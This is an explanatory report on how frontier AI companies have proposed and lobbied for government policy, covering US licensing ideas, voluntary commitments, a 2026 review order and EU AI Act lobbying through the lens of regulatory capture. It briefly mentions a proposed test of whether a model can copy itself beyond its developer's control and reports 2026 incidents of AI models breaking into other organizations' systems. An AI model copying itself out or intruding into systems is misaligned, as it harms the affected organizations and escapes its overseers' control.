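# The role of government in frontier AI, as AI companies propose it

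## Supporting and regulating AI developers: the basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions on most subjects and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a handful of companies do this, and most of them are American. Since 2023 they have published detailed views on what governments should do about them, including which costs the public should cover and which powers officials should not have. Lawmakers listen partly because the companies know things that outsiders do not, such as what their unreleased models can do. The companies also stand to gain or lose more than almost anyone else from lawmakers' decisions. A proposal from one of them may be both the best-informed advice available and a request for favors, and readers can rarely tell from the text alone how much it is of each.

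### The companies and the public bodies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large general-purpose models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centers, and Nvidia designs most of the chips inside them. These three companies depend on AI development but don't always train models themselves. Trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represent many technology firms.

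These firms do not all want the same things. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, for example, while Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on those sales. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and were warned against treating the industry as a single actor.

Lawmakers usually define frontier AI with numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). New York adds a revenue threshold of $500 million a year.

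Congress makes federal law, the executive branch carries it out and the courts interpret it. Congress leaves much of the detail to agencies. Under the usual procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). The White House can also direct agencies through executive orders, without going through Congress.

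The Commerce Department matters most for AI because it controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Control of the federal government will split in January. Donald Trump, a Republican, holds the White House, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats also won enough governorships to hold 30 of the 50.

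### What a government can do

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, opens by describing the state as a potential resource or threat to every industry, because it has the power "to prohibit or compel, to take or give money". Most later work on the subject builds on this article. The ways a government can help or hurt AI developers fall roughly into four groups.

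A government can fund AI through grants, tax credits, public computing or guarantees. A guarantee, often called a backstop, is a promise to cover lenders' or investors' losses if a project fails. Public computing is the mildest of these. In January 2024, for example, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gave researchers free time on computers and AI models, many of them contributed by companies.

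A government can promote the AI industry without giving it money, by speeding up permits, buying its products or helping it sell abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers. Industrial policy means deliberately favoring an industry, whether with money or with other help of this kind.

A government can regulate AI developers through disclosure, testing, liability (making firms pay for harm they cause) and licensing (barring an activity until a public body approves it). New York's frontier AI law, for example, requires disclosure. Large developers must file a statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years.

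Finally, a government can issue a binding order to a single company, as federal officials did to Anthropic in 2026. Voluntary commitments, by contrast, are public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own if the company breaks them.

Support and regulation overlap in practice. A government purchase contract can include conditions that work like regulation. A license burdens the company that holds it but may also keep out later applicants, so a company can sincerely object to a rule and still profit from it.

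### Federal and state power

States have a general power to govern for health, safety and welfare, which courts call the police power, and they do not need Washington's permission to use it. Where a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the Constitution makes the federal law prevail. This is federal preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, set out the forms it takes. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not legislate on a matter. Courts can also infer preemption in several situations:

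- federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, as with nuclear safety
- a company cannot obey both laws at once
- the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve

Courts sometimes start from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the police power, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

A preemptive federal law can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in force and overrides only weaker ones. The choice matters a great deal to frontier developers because states have so far written most of the binding American rules that target them.

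Supporters of preemption generally argue for uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents argue that states can experiment and are closer to voters. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 2026 panel where both sides debated preemption for AI. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses, some of which might withdraw from difficult states. CCIA had counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but that figure overstates the burden because states enacted only 131 of them, and very few of those concern frontier models.

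Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states act as laboratories. He objected to freezing their laws for three years, an idea that had appeared in a House draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Kelley (2026) reported on the draft in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

A president has less power than Congress to override state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 executive order on those laws did not itself preempt any of them, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. By late November 2026 the administration had added a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Congress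 had still not passed a preemption statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or agencies come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. An industry has reason to seek influence over any power that can make or ruin it. Most discussions trace the idea of capture to Stigler's article, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there.

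Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He rejected the view that regulation exists to protect the public and occasionally goes wrong. He thought industries want the state to subsidize them directly, control the entry of rivals, hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fix prices. In his example, butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

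Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer barriers that keep new companies out over cash, since a subsidy attracts new companies that then share it. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to split it with every new one.

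Stigler's main test case was trucking. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states statistically and found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly ran long hauls that trucks could not match, and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks these three factors explained about half of the variation among 48 states. Stigler inferred the purpose of the limits from this correlation with economic interests, which later scholars were less willing to do.

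His list applies fairly easily to AI, apart from price-fixing. Tax credits for data centers are subsidies, and licensing could control entry. AI needs power lines as the airlines needed airports. Cheap Chinese models are substitutes, and according to Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, OpenAI recommended in a March 2025 letter that the government ban models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

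The public seldom stops such arrangements because each firm has a large stake in the rules and each voter a tiny one. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveyed models of several ways firms influence regulators, including "revolving doors" (people moving between agency and industry jobs), lobbying with information, and coercive pressure. It defined capture broadly, as special interests affecting state intervention in any form, and narrowly, as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them.

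Capture can also lead to fewer rules. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call this corrosive capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a book of case studies on capture that they edited, they judge it probably more common today than efforts to expand regulation. Public argument about AI has mostly relied on the older idea that big companies ask for strict rules to shut out small ones. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation, or none.

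### Dependence on the industry's facts

Officials often cannot see the AI they are supposed to regulate, a problem that was less acute with oil and trucking. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this problem for models that developers use only inside the company. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that the law applies to it, but has no authority to demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. New York's filing requirement partly addresses this by making developers identify themselves, while California's frontier law has no such requirement.

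Dickinson adds that agencies struggle to hire specialists, and that even a government specialist would not know how firms weigh trade-offs in their own systems, so officials ask the companies. He argues that dominant firms then offer their internal habits as "best practices", knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to copy them.

Many people would call this information capture, but the term originally had a narrower meaning. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used it to mean gaining control over a rule through excessive information. Because an agency must by law consider everything it receives, well-funded parties can send it so much technical detail that poorer groups give up reading and drop out. This can happen even if officials are determined to resist and the companies don't intend it. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly,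 for any way an industry shapes what policymakers know, including which issues reach them. The early evidence for Wagner's version in AI is thin. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone work this way.

### What a charge of capture has to show

Regulators need to know about an industry to write good rules for it, so contact with companies is not wrong in itself. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", especially where it brings technical expertise. Moss and Carpenter describe a theoretical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, which shows that in complex fields, regulators' decisions may seem to favor industry even when they sincerely pursue the public interest, because they need specialized information that only business has. Such decisions may still be better for the public than banning the activity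 or leaving it unregulated.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a high bar. Whoever alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could dispute and disprove
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

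The fact that an industry benefits from a regulator's decision is not enough to show that it captured the regulator. For example, radio regulators' refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927 was long a textbook case of capture by existing stations. But a study of the case found essentially no evidence that the broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

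Each requirement is hard to meet for AI. The experts in the study by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for regulation, so even the first requirement is open to dispute. Requiring proof of intent excludes much of what Wagner describes. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they think observers diagnose capture far too often. Most of the experts in the Wei study did not think American AI policy was captured, but they spoke in early 2024, before most of the laws and bills now in dispute existed.

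Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter write the benefits of a regulation as B, its costs as K and the loss due to capture as C. They call capture weak if B − K − C is at least η, the smallest net benefit that justifies keeping the regulation, and strong if it is less. Suppose η is zero, and a safety rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4. If capture causes a loss of 3, the rule still has a net benefit of 3, so capture is weak. If the loss is 7, capture is strong, and the public would be better off without the rule.

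The remedy for capture depends on how strong the capture is. Dickinson cites the risk of capture as one reason to rely on general law and avoid new AI-specific statutes. Carpenter and Moss think strong capture is rare, which makes repairing the regulation the usual remedy. Dickinson's main example arguably fits their view better than his. He writes that industry lobbying softened California's 2018 privacy law, but that the law still meaningfully expanded users' rights.

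A single company proposal can be examined along these lines with five questions.

1. What did the company ask for? The details matter, since "regulation" may mean a license or a yearly report.
2. Who would pay for it, and whom would it bind?
3. What did the company stand to gain? A gain proves nothing alone, but it shows where to look for a motive.
4. What did government do? Companies ask for many things that they never get.
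5. What do critics and defenders say? Their quarrel is often over what the public interest is, and a charge of capture needs an answer to that.

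## Licensing and voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate the AI industry and proposed that the government license the most capable models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Congress has not passed a licensing law. Instead, over the next three years, two presidents from opposing parties obtained promises from AI companies that carried no penalty if broken.

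### Altman's proposal

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, recommended that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. The "or" left a lot of room, because a company that only has to register needs nobody's approval. In person he was more definite. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific rules, and Altman proposed:

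1. a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away
2. safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control
3. audits by independent experts, on top of checks by the company and the agency

Every developer of models above the threshold, including OpenAI, would have needed a license. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported that Altman wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train such models. Developers would have paid for the testing, and taxpayers would presumably have funded the agency.

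Altman's reasons mostly concerned future systems. He told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". When Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a license for so broad a technology, Altman answered that the models of 2023 did not need one. He wanted licensing for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems that match people at most mental work, and was unsure when it would arrive. He also wanted international controls, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

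Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and preferred that existing regulators enforce rules for particular risky uses of AI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who also testified, supported an agency and compared the review he wanted to the one for new drugs. He wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, and complained that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us".

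OpenAI would probably have found the rules easier to meet than most companies. Altman testified that it had tested GPT-4, then its best model, for more than six months before releasing it, and had brought in outside experts to look for problems. A law requiring that kind of testing would have made rivals copy what OpenAI already did. Dickinson warns about this pattern, in which dominant firms offer their own habits as best practices. Altman said he held no equity in OpenAI, but the company had announced another multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft that January.

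Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that they influenced how senators understood AI and made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. This is close to Wei and colleagues' broad sense of information capture. A thematic analysis of testimony can show who spoke and what stories they told, but not that any senator would have voted differently after hearing other witnesses.

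### Would a license keep rivals out?

Critics of AI licensing often accuse OpenAI of seeking the kind of entry barrier that Stigler described. The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose that getting a license costs $10 million in tests, audits and lawyers, whatever the size of the company. The amount might not vary much, since the work of testing a model depends on the model and not on how many customers it has. These illustrative figures show what share of revenue the license would take, with and without an exemption for firms that earn less than $500 million a year:

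| Annual revenue | License cost, no exemption | License cost, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm bears 200 times the burden of the largest, relative to its revenue. The usual reply is that a threshold removes the problem. Altman made this point when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law would cover, saying he did not want to slow down startups, individual researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing used in training, though officials would have to change it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

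Whether the reply works depends on which kind of threshold the law uses. A capability threshold exempts small firms that are not trying to compete with OpenAI, but it doesn't protect challengers, who mostly interested Stigler. To compete, a startup has to build a model about as good as OpenAI's, and it then needs a license even if it has only $50 million in revenue. A revenue threshold exempts the challenger, but a well-funded company with few customers could then build a dangerous model without a license, which would defeat the purpose of the law. A computing threshold has some of both problems, because if officials lower it to keep up with better algorithms, it will cover smaller companies.

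But the 20% figure probably exaggerates the barrier. A company that trains frontier models relies mainly on investors' money in its early years. If the challenger had raised $2 billion, a $10 million license would take 0.5% of that, which seems unlikely to decide who enters the market.

Delay could matter much more than the price of a review. If approval took six months, about as long as OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, a startup spending $20 million a month would use up $120 million while it waited, with nothing to sell. An established company could keep selling its previous model. The length of review became one of the main points of dispute when the federal government returned to the idea in 2026.

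By Carpenter and Moss's standard the 2023 proposal was not capture, because Congress never created the license. OpenAI also lost interest. In May 2025 Altman again testified to the Senate, and this time he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. The article contrasted this with his call two years earlier for an agency to license and audit models. A developer that needs a license before release has to wait for it, so the new position was in effect opposition to approval before release. (Whether the government should be able to block a model by law came up again in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic proposed federal safety rules.)

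People who distrusted the 2023 proposal can plausibly cite this change as evidence that OpenAI asked for a license when one was unlikely and powerful models seemed far away. But the change fits badly with the more common accusation that OpenAI wanted the license to shut out competitors. By 2025 OpenAI had more reason to want such a barrier, and it had already asked for the ban on DeepSeek's models. If a license had looked like a good way to keep rivals out, the company would probably have kept asking for one. The new administration may also explain some of the shift, since Trump's officials favored lighter rules.

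### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, two months after Altman's first testimony, President Biden's White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Each company made eight promises:

- to have its own staff and outsiders attack its models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming)
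- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy
- to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- to develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
- to research social risks, including bias and loss of privacy
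- to use AI on major problems, such as the early detection of cancer

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then available, so, like Altman's license, it was aimed at future models. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

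Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the commitments. For example, the promise to research social risks became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then searched for what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

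On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. These six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

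The results varied even more by promise. Companies did best at identifying AI-generated content, with an average of 92.2%, but some earned those points only because they don't make audio or image models. Among the eight that do, the average was 83.9%. Companies averaged 34.4% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models.

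A low score in this study does not necessarily mean a broken promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and the companies had not promised to publish evidence, except in the promise on public reporting. A company could protect its weights very well and publish nothing about it, which may even be good security practice. But at least one company met each weight-security indicator using public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did.

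High scores don't show that the commitments worked either, because the study couldn't measure what the companies would have done without them. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, although both had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing business better. Every company satisfied the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, which is much like advertising. The scoring was also generous where the commitments were vague. Meta got the point on protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material.

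Because of these difficulties, Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each kind of company, and allow public verification, for instance through a progress report six months after signing. The White House had created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments, so the researchers had to devise their own measure.

### Review before release: the June 2026 order

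The federal government took up pre-release review again after April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration had reportedly been considering some kind of vetting since at least the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory. In May Trump abandoned a draft with a voluntary 90-day review.

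The version he signed on June 2, 2026 is White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. The review it sets up works in several steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
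3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can secure critical systems.

Developers do not have to take part. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or any other requirement for government approval of new models. Altman's 2023 proposal would have covered a wider range of dangers, including biological weapons and manipulation, and the agency he proposed could have withdrawn a company's license.

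The companies gained a review that would not delay their products. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut from 90 to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could fit the review in alongside their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that government lawyers had told him these were calendar days, and that the review should apply only to models with a big jump in cyber capabilities. Developers and the government both got a say in who receives early access. The public pays for the testing, while a participating company contributes time and staff and loses some control over its unreleased model.

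*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the arrangement as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutions. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials who help choose partners could use that role against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern had some basis, since the Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

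The agencies finished the detailed framework in August. The White House decided not to publish it, but presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4. Uninvited companies and the public learned about it from leaks. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only state-of-the-art closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out. During the review, even the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model.

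Some smaller companies worried about being left out of the review, although the usual argument about thresholds implies that they should have welcomed it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported their fear that customers would choose "government-approved" closed models over open ones that could not get the same approval. Others thought open developers might benefit, since they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. The complaint matters to the licensing argument because a voluntary review that costs small firms nothing could still favor large ones if buyers treat it as a seal of approval.

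Groups across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), 28 organizations asked Trump to release the framework. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. The letter warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies might enable regulatory capture. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also signed, had earlier called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

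Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view. As of September 10, the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The secrecy makes it hard to judge any of these claims. There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, since a published test would tell attackers what to aim for and might let developers train their models to score below the threshold. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the definition of which companies the framework covers, and the coalition accepted that the government could withhold some parts. Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture would require evidence that the companies shaped the framework to suit themselves. The shorter review period is consistent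 with that, but it could also be explained more simply by Trump wanting AI released quickly.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page agreement with six of them. The six were the chief executives of Google (Pichai), Anthropic (Amodei), Meta (Zuckerberg), xAI (Musk) and Nvidia (Huang), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

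Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and others attended the meeting without signing the accord. Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Before the meeting, company leaders had suggested that the industry should slow frontier development.

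Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the Accord at length. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires the company to make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
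2. An internal team checks that those controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The four layers resemble how large companies already oversee their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a committee of directors. The last two go beyond the 2023 commitments, which did not include outside checks on whether a company's safeguards were working or make any director responsible for them.

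But the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Each company can choose its own evaluator, and presumably pays it, so an evaluator that reports too many problems may lose the contract. The value of the third layer depends largely on which evaluators the companies choose.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it creates no legal duties. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need for public confidence in the technology. He also called the agreement a starting point for industry-wide standards.

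An agreement like this lets the companies show the public some response to the hacking incidents without giving up much, since they decide how to carry it out. It also gives them early influence over any later law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and the text says it may make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations "over time". If Congress did that, smaller developers could be bound by rules that five of their largest competitors and their main chip supplier worked out among themselves. An outside auditor and a board committee are mostly fixed costs, so the $10 million example would apply again unless the law had a threshold.

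A weak promise now may make a stronger law easier to pass, because companies that have publicly called the controls they promised critical to a safe future will find it awkward to oppose a bill requiring them. The 2023 commitments were also made in anticipation of regulation, but three years later Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law.

### What outsiders can check

The texts of 2023 and 2026 differ most in who gets to see the results.

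| | 2023 commitments | June 2026 order | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 16 companies | Developers that choose to | 6 companies |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside red-teaming, and rewards for people who report flaws | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days | One auditor or evaluator chosen by each company |
| Who sees the findings | The public, in part | The government and the developer | The company and its directors |
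| Penalty for breaking a promise | None | None | None |

The 2023 commitments gave the public some information but gave no one much access to the companies' internal work. Seven of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators cover public reporting, including the results of safety tests. Anyone can look up whether a company has published such a report, which made their study possible. Nobody could do the same for the Accord, because none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. If a company announces it, outsiders might learn that it has hired an evaluator and set up a committee, but they would not learn what the evaluator found.

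An evaluator working under the Accord could, however, learn much more than the public did from the 2023 reports. It could examine the controls themselves and might notice, for example, that a company had monitored a model only after release. Whether this is better than public reporting depends on which problems one expects. If companies mostly make mistakes they want to fix, an auditor who has good access and can speak to the directors will probably do more good than a published report. If companies are tempted to hide problems, outsiders need to see the findings, or at least hear from the auditor directly.

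The Accord also leaves out some of what the companies had already promised. Its four layers do not mention protecting model weights, the promise with the lowest average in 2023, although a company's controls may include it. They also omit telling governments or other companies about dangerous incidents, which the 2023 commitments covered at least in general terms. The public knows about the 2026 break-ins partly because the developers chose to disclose them. The Accord requires a company to fix the problem behind such an incident, but not to disclose the incident.

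## Company lobbying on the EU AI Act

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a comprehensive AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each wrote a version, and the three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It also binds American companies that want to operate in the EU market (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, 2024).

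The Act mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or grading exams. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, the company must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the rules. The 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, so companies spent much of the next three years lobbying over how the Act should treat them.

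### OpenAI's requests in 2022

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, made it public in TIME the following June, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. OpenAI wanted four changes:

1. General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk if their developer rules out high-risk uses, regularly looks for misuse and takes reasonable steps against it.
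2. Parliament should drop a plan to class text generators as high-risk if readers could mistake their output for human writing. OpenAI thought the Act's labeling rules were enough.
3. Developers should be able to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment.
4. The employment and education categories should cover only systems that materially affect people's opportunities, which would leave out tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions.

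The first request responded to a Council draft that took the exemption away from any company with "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this gave companies a reason not to look for misuse. The objection seems right whatever OpenAI's motive was, but the company also stood to gain a lot, because most of the high-risk duties would fall on customers who built hiring or grading tools with its models. OpenAI could argue that the risk depends on what the customer does, but a customer usually cannot inspect the training data or test the model as thoroughly as its developer can.

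Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the white paper for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. The white paper did not flatly contradict Altman's testimony, which sought licenses only for future models, and in both OpenAI preferred light rules for the products it was already selling.

### The negotiations of 2023

In March 2023 the European Parliament's lead negotiators proposed to class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year up to October, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark.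 By June, Parliament had moved to a separate category of "foundation models" with lighter duties, a change OpenAI told TIME it supported.

Companies had much more access than their critics. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page table rewording dozens of articles, laid out like the negotiators' working document. Microsoft adjusted its position to a new plan for tiers of foundation models four days before the press reported the plan.

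Mistral, a French startup founded in May 2023, had a different interest because it wanted to challenge OpenAI. One of its founding advisers, the former French digital minister Cédric O, wrote that the foundation model rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organize an open letter in which 150 European companies repeated the fixed-cost argument, warning of disproportionate compliance costs. France, which hoped to build its own AI industry, supported their position. In the autumn France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

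The table compares some of the companies' requests with the Act that the European Union (2024) adopted.

| Request | Who made it | Did the final Act include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes. Models have their own set of duties |
| Drop the high-risk category for human-like text | OpenAI | Yes. Labeling rules apply instead |
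| Leave out tools that only assist human decisions | OpenAI | Largely. Listed systems can escape if they pose no significant risk, for instance by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" |
| Let safety updates skip a new assessment | OpenAI | Only for changes that the first assessment already planned for |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Largely. Developers of the most capable models must test them, but may do so internally |
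| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video | Microsoft | No. Users must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and developers must mark generated text |
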